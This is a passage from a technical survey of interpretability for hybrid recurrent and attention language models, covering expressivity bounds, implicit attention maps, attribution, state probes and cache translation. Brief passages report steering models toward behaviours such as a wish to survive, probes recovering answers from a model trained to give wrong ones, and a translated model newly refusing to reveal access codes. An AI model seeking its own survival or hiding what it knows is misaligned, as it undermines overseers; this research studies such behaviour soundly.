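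*Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (Eitan, Yehudai and Maron, 2026) studies a block with one full-attention layer and any number of recurrent layers. Let d be the number of components in each recurrent state, p the bits per component, and r the number of recurrent layers after the attention layer. The paper proves that a block which always answers correctly must have pd(r + 1) at least proportional to √n, however many recurrent layers come before the attention layer.

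Their proof divides the model's computation among three people:

- The first knows both functions but not x. She runs the model up to x and passes on the recurrent states that the others will need.
- The second knows f₁ and x. He computes the last token's query and passes on what it retrieves from the f₁ part of the text.
- The third knows f₂ and x. She adds what the query retrieves from the f₂ part, completes the computation and gives the answer.

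Their messages contain about pd(r + 1) bits in total. By a classical theorem, three people with this division of knowledge need at least on the order of √n bits to find the answer, so pd(r + 1) must be at least on the order of √n for the model to find it.

Eitan and colleagues say their definition of a block covers designs including Kimi K3. One of K3's recurrent layers holds about 25 million bits. Ignoring constant factors, the limit would begin to matter for a block of this size when n is around 25 million squared, or 6 × 10¹⁴. K3 also has 24 attention layers, and the proof covers only one.

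Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention*, proved a limit for hybrids with several attention layers. Their task is a chain of L functions. A transformer with L + 1 attention layers can solve it while its size grows only as a power of the logarithm of the prompt length n. A hybrid with L − 1 attention layers can't, even with 2^(3L²) linear layers after each of them, if

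Hdp ≤ n^(1/2^(4L+2))

Here H is the number of heads, d the dimension of each head and p the bits per number.

The proof gives each function to a different player. An attention layer lets each player collect a few bits per token from all players with earlier parts of the text, while a recurrent layer only passes a fixed-size message from each player to the next. There are far more possible functions than possible messages, so many functions must produce the same messages. Ye and colleagues fix the messages one layer at a time and show that this still leaves a large set of functions that the last player can't tell apart, although some of them require different answers.

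This result doesn't apply to existing models because they are far too large to meet its size condition. With L = 2, the theorem compares a hybrid with one attention layer and 4,096 linear layers to a transformer with three attention layers, and it requires Hdp ≤ n^(1/1024). For a million-token prompt, the right-hand side is about 1.01, and even Hdp = 2 would require a prompt of at least 2^1024 tokens. Because the hybrid has fewer attention layers than the transformer, the theorem shows that recurrent layers can't always replace missing attention layers, not that hybrids reason worse than transformers.

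Merrill and colleagues proved that a hybrid can solve their task, in which changing variables point to entries in a list, at any length. A purely recurrent model can't, because the list outgrows its state. A transformer can't either, assuming a standard but unproved conjecture about the limits of shallow circuits. In the proof, the precision of the model's numbers can grow with the logarithm of the text's length. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves a different advantage for hybrids at constant precision, without relying on an unproved conjecture.

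### Possible models and trained models

An impossibility proof applies to every model that meets its assumptions, but a construction, such as the copying transformer, shows only that suitable weights exist. Training may not find them. Trained recurrent models also fail well before their state runs out of space.

Jelassi and colleagues trained models with about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba. Lack of space doesn't explain the difference, because a 300-letter string carries about 1,400 bits and the Mamba model's state had roughly 1.6 million numbers. When the models were trained on strings of up to 50 tokens, Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost as soon as the test strings were longer than that. A transformer with the position scheme from their construction remained almost perfect up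 to 1,000 tokens. It also seemed to have learned a method similar to the one in the construction, because its accuracy held up when the text repeated runs of up to four tokens and fell when the repeated runs were longer.

They found a similar gap in models trained on ordinary text. Given a phone book with at least 70 entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters looked up numbers more accurately than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion.

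State size matters in practice, even far below the counting bound. Arora and colleagues (2024) varied the state size of several designs and found that a larger state almost always improved recall within each design. Designs with states of equal size still differed in recall, so how a layer uses its state also matters. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) reports the same trend for gated linear attention, which needed a larger state as the number of pairs grew. Softmax attention stayed above 99.9% throughout.

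Eitan and colleagues trained small blocks, each with one attention layer followed by four layers that needed fewer resources, on functions over 25 to 30 numbers. With linear attention in those four layers, accuracy was almost 100% for one lookup but 58% for two. It rose to 99% for two when the later layers could instead follow a chain of two lookups through the attention layer's cache. The models were tiny, but the result suggests that hybrids can have trouble with consecutive lookups at input lengths where the theorems impose no meaningful limit.

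### One state, many texts

The counting argument also limits what an analyst can learn from a state. If there are more possible texts than states, at least two texts must lead to the same state, and an analyst who has only that state cannot tell which of them the model read. For K3's recurrent layers, such overlaps are unavoidable only beyond about 100 million tokens, but they can happen much sooner. A decay near zero erases almost everything before it. Even a decay of 0.5 per token reduces an entry to less than a thousandth of its original size after ten tokens, and rounding can then remove what is left. In the earlier example, the delta rule also produced the same state for a two-token text and a three-token text.

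A state therefore doesn't necessarily identify the text that produced it. The proofs don't show that any two particular texts share a state, or that a trained state has lost a particular fact. Probes can test directly whether a fact has been lost. Even if only one text could have produced a state, working backwards from the state to that text could still be impractical.

In a purely recurrent model, two texts that lead to exactly the same state across all layers also lead to the same predictions for any continuation. An analyst therefore needs only the state and the weights to predict the model's behaviour, but may also need the text to find out which words produced that state. In a hybrid model, predicting behaviour also requires the KV cache, whose per-token entries may differ between texts that leave the recurrent layers in the same state.

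An analyst who has the complete text and the weights can rerun the model and recompute every key, value, decay and intermediate state. The many-to-one problem then no longer applies, because the analyst doesn't have to infer the past from the final state. But the rerun has to follow the original arithmetic closely, since rounding differences can build up over thousands of updates.

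## Recovering token-to-token influence from a recurrence

A recurrent layer's gates are the numbers that set how much it fades, erases and writes at each token. An analyst can rerun the text, record the keys, values and gates, and calculate from them how much each earlier token contributed to a given output. The resulting table of token-to-token weights is called an implicit attention map.

### Unrolling the update

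All the update rules introduced earlier have the form

Sₜ = AₜSₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

where the matrix Aₜ fades or erases old content, and βₜ is 1 for rules without a write strength. Replacing Sₜ₋₁ by its own update, then Sₜ₋₂, and so on back to an empty state gives

Sₜ = Σᵢ (Aₜ…Aᵢ₊₁) βᵢkᵢvᵢᵀ

Each token's write therefore passes through the matrices of all later tokens. A query then retrieves

oₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ = Σᵢ wₜᵢvᵢ, where wₜᵢ = βᵢqₜᵀ(Aₜ…Aᵢ₊₁)kᵢ

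This is a weighted sum of values, as in softmax attention. With decay alone, as in Mamba-2, the weight is the match between query and key multiplied by every decay since the token:

wₜᵢ = (αₜ…αᵢ₊₁)(qₜ·kᵢ)

Under the delta rule, Aₜ is I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ, and the weight of the previous token is

wₜ,ₜ₋₁ = βₜ₋₁[qₜ·kₜ₋₁ − βₜ(qₜ·kₜ)(kₜ·kₜ₋₁)]

The subtracted term is the part of the earlier write that the newest token erased. For older tokens, each token in between adds another such correction.

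### The weights on three keys

In the earlier example, a layer stored 5, 7 and 10 under the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The table shows the weights when a query equal to the first key reads the final state. In the softmax row, the query is 20 times as long.

| Rule | First token (5) | Second token (7) | Third token (10) | Sum of weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.9997 | 0.0000 | 0.0003 | 1 | 5.00 |
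| Plain sum | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 11 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 8.5 |
| Delta rule | 0.64 | −0.48 | 0.6 | 0.76 | 5.84 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.32 | −0.24 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 5.92 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 0.64 | −0.24 | 0.6 | 1 | 7.52 |

For the delta rule, 0.64 × 5 − 0.48 × 7 + 0.6 × 10 = 5.84, which matches the earlier result.

The second token has a negative weight although its key is perpendicular to the query. Before the third token arrived, the first two weights were 1 and 0. To store the third token's value, 10, the layer first subtracted what the third key already retrieved, including 0.8 × 7 from the second token. Because the first key overlaps with the third, 0.6 of that subtraction also applies to what the first key retrieves. The weight between two tokens therefore depends on the keys and gates of the tokens in between.

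The weights also aren't shares of the output. The simplest form of linear attention lacks softmax's normalization for each query, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out, and the later rules don't restore it. For example, under the delta rule the third token contributes 6, which is 103% of the output.

A weight also doesn't show what would happen without the token. Without the third token, the output would have been 5 instead of 5.84, a difference of only 0.84. The third token added 6 but also erased 5.16, and this erasure appears in the map as lower weights for the first two tokens. The map does show exactly how this layer's output would change if a token's value changed while all keys, queries and gates stayed the same. For example, raising the stored 10 to 11 would raise the output by 0.6.

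### Hidden attention in Mamba

In *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) unrolled the first version of Mamba in this way. Each component of the layer's input, called a channel, has its own decay rates and therefore its own map. A small image-processing Mamba has 384 channels, while a comparable transformer has three attention heads, so each Mamba layer yields 128 times as many maps. Each channel's map is also a sum of N maps, one for each of the N numbers in its state. Ali and colleagues count these separately and estimate that a Mamba layer has roughly 100N times as many maps as a transformer layer.

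Newer layers are easier to inspect because all the value components in a head share one map. Kimi K3 has 96 maps in each recurrent layer, or 6,624 in total.

Ali and colleagues averaged the maps over channels, then combined the layers into a single map using attention rollout, which adds a direct path from each position to itself and multiplies the layers' maps together. A third method, attribution, also used gradients to highlight what mattered for a particular answer.

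They tested these explanations mainly on image classifiers, in which each token represents a patch of the picture. They covered the patches that an explanation ranked as most relevant and measured how far accuracy fell. The table shows average accuracy as they covered more of the picture, so a lower number means a better explanation. The middle column comes from *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Zimerman, Ali and Wolf, 2024), which extended the map from the recurrence to the rest of the layer.

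| Explanation | Mamba, recurrence only | Mamba, whole layer | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the maps | 17.3 | 13.3 | 20.7 |
| Attention rollout | 18.8 | 12.8 | 20.6 |
| Attribution with gradients | 16.6 | 11.4 | 15.4 |

Comparisons between the two Mamba columns are safer than comparisons with the transformer. When Ali and colleagues covered the least relevant patches first, Mamba also lost more accuracy than the transformer, which suggests it is simply more sensitive to missing patches. They warn against using such scores to conclude that one model is more explainable than another. On film reviews, their Mamba explanations did about as well as those from a transformer method applied to BERT, an older language model, but these scores are not directly comparable either.

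### What happens around the recurrence

The whole-layer map did better because a Mamba layer also mixes neighbouring tokens before the recurrence and scales the result afterwards. Zimerman and colleagues write the complete map as a product of four matrices:

H = W α̂ Z M

M is a short filter that mixes each token with the few before it, Z is the scaling from the nonlinear function SiLU, α̂ is the unrolled recurrence, and W is a gate on the output. In a test that used the attribution maps to outline objects in pictures, the full product classified 79.6% of pixels correctly, compared with 72.4% for the recurrence alone. Leaving out only the filter gave 70.0%, lower than the recurrence alone.

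The delta-rule layers have similar filters. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) describes a typical DeltaNet layer in which queries, keys and values all pass through a filter and SiLU before the recurrence. In Kimi K3, each filter combines four tokens, so a large weight at position 40 may reflect any of the tokens from 37 to 40.

That weight cannot be divided exactly among the four, because SiLU of a sum is not the sum of the SiLUs. Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LaTIM*, approximated the division by applying SiLU to each token's part separately. The error more than doubled from the first third of the layers to the last third. When they retrained a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 without SiLU, the decomposition became exact and translation quality barely changed (83.3 against 83.4), although they tested this only on a small model.

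Pitorro and Treviso also used a task whose correct map is approximately known. They trained small models to repeat a string of 50 tokens, so each output should depend on the matching input token or its immediate neighbours. Their method measures the size of the vector that each token contributes rather than its weight alone, so a large weight on a tiny value counts for little. They scored the maps by average precision, which is 1 when a map ranks all the correct pairs first. For Mamba-2, the hidden-attention map scored 0.49 and the best version of their method scored 0.86. For Mamba-1, the scores were 0.36 and 0.47.

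### The dispute over attention as explanation

Even a perfect implicit map might be a poor explanation, since researchers have long disagreed about whether ordinary attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied text classifiers in which a recurrent network processed the text and a single attention layer then summarized it. If the weights showed which words mattered, they should agree with other measures of importance, such as the effect of a small change to each word. On film reviews, the rank correlation with this measure was only 0.37, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was about 0.65 with a simpler network that processed each word separately. This suggests that the correlation was low partly because the recurrent network had already mixed information from other words into each position's vector before the attention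 layer weighted it.

Jain and Wallace also searched for different attention weights that left the prediction unchanged. For one negative review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the alternative weights emphasized "was", but the classifier gave the same score. They argued that the two words could not both be responsible for the score.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not this second argument. A model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so replacing the weights by hand breaks the connection that might make them meaningful. The search was also loosely constrained, because an average film review has 179 weights and the classifier reduces them to a single score. They instead trained complete models to predict the same labels with different attention, then tested the weights by giving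 them to a simpler model that could not see neighbouring words. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. But on one medical task, the alternative weights did as well as the originals. They concluded that attention can provide an explanation, though not necessarily the only one.

Bastings and Filippova (2020) noted in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that the debate over whether attention explains a model's predictions was mostly about simple classifiers with one attention mechanism, and asked why researchers didn't use methods designed to measure the importance of inputs. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) still found no definitive theoretical support for either side.

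Both objections apply to implicit maps. In the three-key example, weights of 0, 0 and 0.584 would also give 5.84. A K3 head's output has 128 components, so on any text longer than 128 tokens, infinitely many sets of weights would produce the same output. The unrolled weights still differ from the other sets because they follow from the keys and gates the layer used. The objection about mixing is harder to answer, because the filters mix tokens before the recurrence and each further layer mixes them again. An exact map of one layer is therefore little help in finding which words in the prompt determined the answer.

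### Relevance propagation

Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, cited this dispute as a reason to trace the prediction itself back through the network. Their method starts with the model's output score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, until each input token has a relevance score. The total should stay the same at each step.

A standard way to estimate a token's influence is to multiply each input by its gradient, but this overcounts when a layer multiplies two quantities that both depend on the text. Suppose a gate of 0.5 multiplies a content value of 10, giving 5. The gradient method assigns 0.5 × 10 = 5 to the content and 10 × 0.5 = 5 to the gate, for a total of 10, which is twice the actual output. MambaLRP treats the gates inside the recurrence as constants, so the content receives all 5. At the gate on the layer's output, it assigns half to the gate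 and half to the content.

Inside the recurrence, relevance therefore follows the implicit attention weights, and the method leaves out how the tokens set the gates. This simplification improved the explanations. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared how fast a prediction changed when they removed the most relevant words first and when they removed the least relevant first. A larger gap means a more faithful explanation. On film reviews, the gap fell from 1.98 to 0.58 when they stopped holding the recurrence's gates constant. With a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba model, MambaLRP scored 1.25, compared with 0.63 for the gradient-based version of hidden attention and 0.43 for attention rollout.

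These results show that a gradient, which measures the effect of a tiny change, is a poor guide to what a gate did, so the gates may still be important.

The ranking of methods also depends on the test. On Pitorro and Treviso's copying task with Mamba-1, MambaLRP scored 0.22, below hidden attention's 0.36. One likely reason is that MambaLRP traces influence through the whole network, whereas the other maps came from the layer where the copying occurred.

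### Including the gates

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu et al., 2026) extended this kind of tracing to Gated DeltaNet and to hybrids, and included the gates. The method runs the model twice on the same fixed response, once with the original prompt and once with selected tokens replaced by an end-of-text token. It then divides the difference in the response's log-probability among the replaced tokens. Each token's share is its score, which is positive if the token supported the response and negative if it opposed it.

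In place of gradients, they use the actual differences between the two runs. Suppose a gate rises from 0.4 to 0.5 and the content from 2 to 10, so their product rises from 0.8 to 5. The method multiplies each change by the average of the other quantity:

- gate: 0.1 × 6 = 0.6
- content: 8 × 0.45 = 3.6

The two parts add up to the full change of 4.2. For the gated delta rule, Liang and colleagues derive two such divisions for the whole recurrence, one for each order of the two runs, and average them. Credit then passes back through values, keys, queries and both gates. In the three-key example, if masking the third token prevented its write, the token would be credited with its net effect of 0.84 instead of 6.

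The total is exact, but its division between the gate and the content is partly a convention, since assigning 0.2 to the gate and 4 to the content would also add up to 4.2. The scores also depend on the replacement token, because a different token would change the second run.

Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet layers, using 1,243 examples from 13 tasks. They compared it with FlashTrace, an earlier method for tracing long responses. On 48 questions that required combining facts, they took each method's highest-ranked sentences, up to 30% of the text. DeltaTrace's selection included every supporting fact for 95.8% of the questions, compared with 58.3% for FlashTrace's. When they deleted the highest-ranked tokens, the response's probability fell faster with DeltaTrace on 9 of the 13 tasks. It did worse on the three tasks that asked about several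 keys at once, but better on the three that asked for several values of one key.

This is good evidence that researchers can trace a hybrid model's answers back to its prompt. It is weaker evidence that they can trace influence through the recurrent layers, because the tests score the whole model, and researchers could find the right sentences mainly by tracing through the attention layers.

### Maps of very long texts

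The size of a complete implicit map grows with the square of the text's length. For the longest text that Kimi K3 accepts, one head's map has about 550 billion weights and takes 1.1 terabytes at two bytes each. The maps for all 6,624 recurrent heads would take 7.3 petabytes. A softmax head's map is just as large, so the problem isn't specific to recurrent layers.

The weights for a single output take much less work to compute. The analyst starts with the query as the working vector and moves backwards through the tokens. At each token, the analyst takes the dot product of the working vector and the token's key, then multiplies it by the write strength to get the weight. The analyst then multiplies the working vector by the transpose of that token's matrix A. This needs only one pass and a working vector of 128 numbers per head.

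The pass needs every token's key and gates, which a recurrent layer discards after use. Storing them for a million tokens would take about 52 gigabytes per K3 layer at two bytes per number, while the layer's state takes 3 MiB. An attention layer already has the keys in its cache.

An analyst might save work by computing influence only from the most recent tokens, since older writes usually fade. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) used this fading in *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* to rebuild recurrent states approximately from recent text. Two Qwen hybrids kept over 99% of their average benchmark performance, but Olmo Hybrid kept only 91.4% on the RULER recall tests. The attention layers still had their complete caches and could have made up for information missing from the rebuilt states, so good scores don't prove that the distant weights were negligible. In Kimi Delta Attention,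 a few slowly fading rows of the state could still hold information from an early token, which a map that stopped at a fixed distance would miss.

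## Reading the recurrent state with probes and projections

Tracing influence from token to token requires the complete text. Researchers can instead test what information a model's internal numbers contain at one moment. In a recurrent model, the result depends heavily on which numbers they choose and how they read them.

### State, layer output and residual stream

Researchers can probe a recurrent layer in three places. The state matrix holds everything the layer has kept. The layer's output contains only what the current token's query retrieved from the matrix, after some scaling and mixing. The residual stream is the vector that runs from layer to layer, and each layer adds its output to it.

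The three differ greatly in size. In the 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model studied in *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026), each layer's state has 1,048,576 numbers, 256 times as many as the residual stream's 4,096.

In the earlier three-key example, the delta rule ended with the state (5.84, 8.12). A query equal to the first key retrieves 5.84, and the output contains no trace of the 8.12. The state can therefore hold information that a probe of the output misses. A probe of the state may read 8.12, but that doesn't show that any later query will retrieve it. If a probe of the residual stream finds information, attributing it to the state is even harder, because it could have come from the layer's short filter, another layer or, in a hybrid, attention.

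### Transformer methods on Mamba and RWKV

Mamba and RWKV, another family of recurrent language models, have the same kind of residual stream as a transformer, so methods that read this stream need little adaptation. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose tried three such methods in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024).

The logit lens and the tuned lens show how a prediction develops from layer to layer. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an intermediate vector to guess the next token. The tuned lens first passes the vector through a linear map trained for that layer. In Mamba and RWKV models of up to about 3 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved with depth, as they do in transformers. In Mamba's earliest layers, the lenses mostly returned the input token, because Mamba uses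 the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens.

The second method looks for knowledge that a model doesn't express. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba and a similar transformer, BTLM, on eleven tasks. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. The researchers trained probes on easy questions in prompts that mentioned Alice, then tested them on hard questions in prompts that mentioned Bob. They scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random true answer above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

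| Probe | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between class averages | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Behind these averages, scores varied widely between tasks. Logistic regression on Mamba scored 0.97 for sentiment but about 0.5 for modular addition and squaring. Where the probes worked, they recovered the right answer from a model trained to give the wrong one. A probe can therefore decode information that the model does not base its answer on.

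The third method, steering, changes the vectors as well as reading them. The researchers averaged the residual stream over answers that showed a behaviour, such as a wish to survive, and subtracted the average over answers that didn't. They then added a multiple of the difference to the residual stream while the model ran. Across seven behaviours, this changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and it hardly affected sycophancy or refusal.

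Paulo and colleagues worked with the recurrent state itself only in their steering experiments. They computed the same kind of difference between states, and adding it also changed the models' behaviour. Steering the state and the stream together had slightly more effect than steering either alone, but less than the sum of the two effects, perhaps because a change to the stream already alters the state. In one example, they took the difference between the states for "Use French" and "Write in English" and added half of it to RWKV's state just before the answer. The model then told a story in French about a dog. This is a single chosen example, but it shows that a simple difference between states can carry an instruction.

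The lenses and knowledge probes read only the residual stream, so their success says little about whether researchers can read a state.

### Near-identical sentence vectors

In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) probed the state of a 130-million-parameter Mamba, and the results looked poor. They hoped the state would serve as a ready-made summary of a sentence. They compared several ways of extracting a sentence vector on five tasks: sentiment in short film reviews, sentiment in long film reviews, grammatical acceptability, paraphrase detection and sentence similarity. As a reference, they used RoBERTa, a transformer of about the same size that processes text in both directions.

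The table shows three of the tasks. The grammar score is a Matthews correlation, which is 0 for a classifier that always gives the same answer and 1 for a perfect one. The similarity score is a rank correlation with human ratings, computed without training a probe. The last column gives the average cosine between the vectors of different sentences in the similarity task, where 1 means they all point the same way.

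| Sentence vector | Short reviews (% correct) | Grammar | Similarity | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, average of token outputs | 84.4 | 0.253 | 0.236 | 0.9966 |
| Mamba, outputs at 32-token intervals | 80.5 | 0.246 | 0.316 | 0.9999 |
| Mamba, final state | 79.0 | 0.000 | 0.281 | 0.9992 |
| RoBERTa, average of token outputs | 87.7 | 0.475 | 0.650 | 0.9839 |

In a separate sample of 1,000 sentence pairs, the final states also had a mean cosine similarity of 0.9999. On the grammar task, in all three training runs, the probe labelled all 1,043 test sentences acceptable, including the 322 that weren't. Wagh and Singh concluded that the raw state points in almost the same direction whatever the sentence, so the probe receives a nearly constant input and can only predict the more common class.

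Their own results make this explanation doubtful. A constant input couldn't yield 79.0% on short reviews, because only about half of them are positive. On sentence similarity, the final state did better than the average of the token outputs, even though its vectors were more alike.

A cosine near 1 is also compatible with plenty of information. Suppose every sentence vector is the sum of a large part m, shared by all sentences, and a small part d of its own, which is perpendicular to m and to the other sentences' small parts. If each d is 1% as long as m, the cosine between two sentences is

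1/(1 + 0.01²) ≈ 0.9999

Subtracting m would make the cosine 0, and a probe could then easily tell the sentences apart. But the probe in this experiment rescaled each sentence vector separately, which leaves the shared part in place.

Wagh and Singh probably also lost information when they read the state. Each channel of this Mamba's state has 16 numbers, which they averaged into one before training the probe. A channel containing 3, −3 and fourteen zeros has the same average, 0, as one containing 5, −5 and fourteen zeros. Mamba itself computes a weighted sum of the 16 numbers, with weights that depend on the current token. Averaging instead uses the same arbitrary weights, 1/16 each, for every sentence.

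The zero result on grammar is therefore better evidence that the state was read poorly than that it lacks grammatical information. But it doesn't show that the full state contains this information. A probe on all 16 numbers per channel, with the shared part removed, would test whether it does.

### A state that looks random

A state that looks meaningless can become readable with a better method of reading it. In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) trained small models on multi-query associative recall, the test with several lookups per list. They studied a one-layer Mamba without its gates and nonlinear functions, and its trained state looked like random numbers.

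They then projected the state onto the vocabulary. For each possible key token, the model's weights determine the query that the layer would form. Reading the state with that query gives a vector, which the output weights turn into a score for each possible value token. Doing this for all keys at once takes two matrix products:

H = Π_out h Π_query

Here h is the state, Π_query holds one query per token in the vocabulary, and Π_out turns retrieved vectors into token scores. The resulting table H has a column for each key and a row for each value, and its large entries closely matched the pairs in the text. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe in one respect, because the projection uses only the model's own weights and the pattern could not have come from a separately trained classifier.

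The state looks random because the model has to fit many tokens into few dimensions. It gives them directions that are nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular, much as a hash table in ordinary software scatters its entries across a limited number of slots. The overlaps make each lookup noisy, and Koren and colleagues derived the approximate probability that a single lookup succeeds:

p ≈ Φ(√(ND/(F + N)) − √(2 ln V))

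N is the state dimension, D the length of a token's vector, F the number of stored pairs, V the vocabulary size, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. With 16 stored pairs and a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives 19% when N and D are both 16, 81% when they are 32, and more than 99.9% when they are 64. Trained models followed this curve closely, and models with their gates and nonlinear functions restored followed a similar curve after the researchers adjusted a constant.

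The projection is harder to apply to a large language model. In a deep layer, the query for a token depends on the surrounding text, so no fixed list covers all the queries the layer could form. The stored values are also intermediate results that may not correspond to any word. An analyst could collect queries from real texts and use them to read the state, but would see only what those queries retrieve.

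### Whether a forgotten item is still in the state

Yarden and colleagues used phone books to test whether a model that answers wrongly failed to store the right answer or stored it but failed to retrieve it. They told a Mamba-2 model which name to look for before showing it the list, so it needed to remember only one number. Accuracy still fell as the list grew. Putting the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long lists. A second Mamba-2 model, Codestral-Mamba, showed the same trend.

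The researchers tested whether the state contained the answer by replacing the phone numbers with 20 possible professions and training a linear probe for each layer to predict the right one. Each probe received all 1,048,576 numbers in its layer's state. The researchers shifted each number by its average and rescaled it by its spread, so that a large shared component couldn't hide small differences. They recorded states from 15,000 texts, after the target entry and after later entries, and kept a fifth of the texts for testing.

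Without the "target" mark, the profession was harder to decode at every stage and became decodable only in later layers. Yarden and colleagues concluded that the model had stored the item poorly, rather than stored it well and failed to retrieve it.

A low probe score is weaker evidence than a high one, because each probe had about 21 million weights but only 12,000 training texts, and a linear probe misses information encoded nonlinearly. The comparison between marked and unmarked lists is more reliable, since both used the same kind of probe. The mark might still have made the profession easier for a linear probe to read, as well as making the model store it more strongly.

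Further probes suggested why storage failed. In Mamba-2, a single gate per token controls both writing and fading. To open the gate for the right entry, a layer needs to receive a vector that already marks the entry as relevant. The researchers trained probes to tell the target entry from the others:

- With the mark, relevance was decodable from the residual stream within one or two layers. Without it, decodability levelled off only after nearly ten.
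- In the gates, decodability began to rise near the layer where relevance first appeared in the stream, but it took roughly ten layers to build up.

In some layers that mattered for recall, relevance was therefore perfectly decodable from the stream, but the gates hardly reflected it, even though they needed that information.

Yarden and colleagues treated these probe results as correlations and tested the gates directly. They ran the model on the marked list, saved the gate values for the ten digits of the right number, and inserted them while the model read the unmarked list. Accuracy rose almost to the level of the marked list, and the reverse swap lowered it to the level of the unmarked list. Multiplying the same gates by a constant could bring accuracy close to 100% or close to zero. These results are good evidence that weak writing to the recurrent state caused the failures.

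This explanation applies to lists that follow the question. In Allen-Zhu's birth-year test the question came last, so recall may have failed there for a different reason. The phone-book result also differs from that of Jelassi and colleagues, whose Mamba model answered perfectly when the query came first. They trained their model on the task itself, whereas the phone-book models learned from general text or code.

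### Translating memory between models

Another way to find out what stored context contains is to give it to a different model. When a conversation moves from one model to another, the second normally has to process the whole history again. Kvedaras and Rasymas (2026), in *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*, avoided this by converting the first model's stored context into the second's format. For attention layers, they fitted linear maps from the first model's cache entries to the second's, one token at a time, but recurrent states needed other methods.

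Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.8-27B each have 48 Gated DeltaNet layers with states of the same shape, so the translator could copy each state directly. It could then correct each head's matrix S with two fitted matrices A and B:

Ŝ = ASB

Plain copying preserved performance on question answering even without the correction, which suggests that the two generations arrange their states in much the same way. The correction brought the target's predictions slightly closer to those it made from its own memory, lowering the KL divergence between the two from 0.019 to 0.016. Copying the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8's states into Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a less closely related model, did harm, so a reading method fitted to one model's states may not work on another's.

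In the second pair, the source model, Kimi-VL, had no recurrent states to copy because all 27 of its layers use latent attention. Its target, Kimi Linear, has 20 recurrent layers and 7 attention layers. For each token, the translator estimated the input each recurrent layer would have received, then ran Kimi Linear's update rule over these estimates.

This translation kept the gist of a text but lost exact details. In texts of 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, the target reproduced a six-digit access code in only 9% of cases, although it got about 60% of the digits right. Kvedaras and Rasymas recovered the missing detail from Kimi-VL's first layer. That layer caches a vector for each token that depends only on the token itself, so they computed the vector for all 163,840 tokens in the vocabulary and matched each cached vector to the nearest one. They then gave the translator Kimi Linear's embedding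 of each recovered token. With this addition, the target reproduced the code in 99% of cases. In texts of 64,000 tokens, it reproduced 10 of 12 codes, up from none.

The improvement shows how much text can be recovered from a per-token cache. Even in the least readable attention layer of any model tested, a simple linear method identified at least 20% of the tokens, and it typically identified 50% to 80%. The method works because each cache entry belongs to one position. A recurrent state has no per-position entries to match, and different texts can produce the same state.

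Kvedaras and Rasymas also tested where the access code was stored. In the version that recovered few codes, they replaced parts of the translated memory with the memory that Kimi Linear would have built from the text:

| Replaced part | Codes recalled |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% |
| Entries of one attention layer, layer 19 | 100% |
| States of all 20 recurrent layers | 3% |

The exact digits therefore reached the answer through attention. The states were still necessary, because the target recalled no codes when given translated attention entries but empty states. Empty states may also have disrupted the model more generally. In the Qwen pair, they made the target start a new system message in 237 of 300 answers, so this test can't show that the states held any part of the code.

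Moving stored context from one model to the other also transferred habits. Qwen3.5 begins 32% of its answers on one test with a space, and Qwen3.8 never does. After receiving plain copies of Qwen3.5's states, Qwen3.8 began 28% of its answers with a space, and the matrix correction removed the habit. When Qwen3.5 received the corrected translation of Qwen3.8's states, it refused to reveal 6 of 100 access codes on the grounds that they were sensitive, which it never did with its own memory. A probe for facts in the document would miss these habits, and the average KL divergence didn't show them either.

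*LatentPort* (2026) reports a similar transfer from a 4-billion-parameter hybrid to a 9-billion-parameter one. Context from the right document improved prediction by 0.948 nats (natural-logarithm units) per token compared with shuffled context. The shuffle changed both the attention cache and the recurrent states, so this figure doesn't show which of them held the document's content.

### Sparse autoencoders

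A probe finds only the properties labeled in its training data. A sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels, learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and rebuilds each internal vector as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then check which texts activate each feature.

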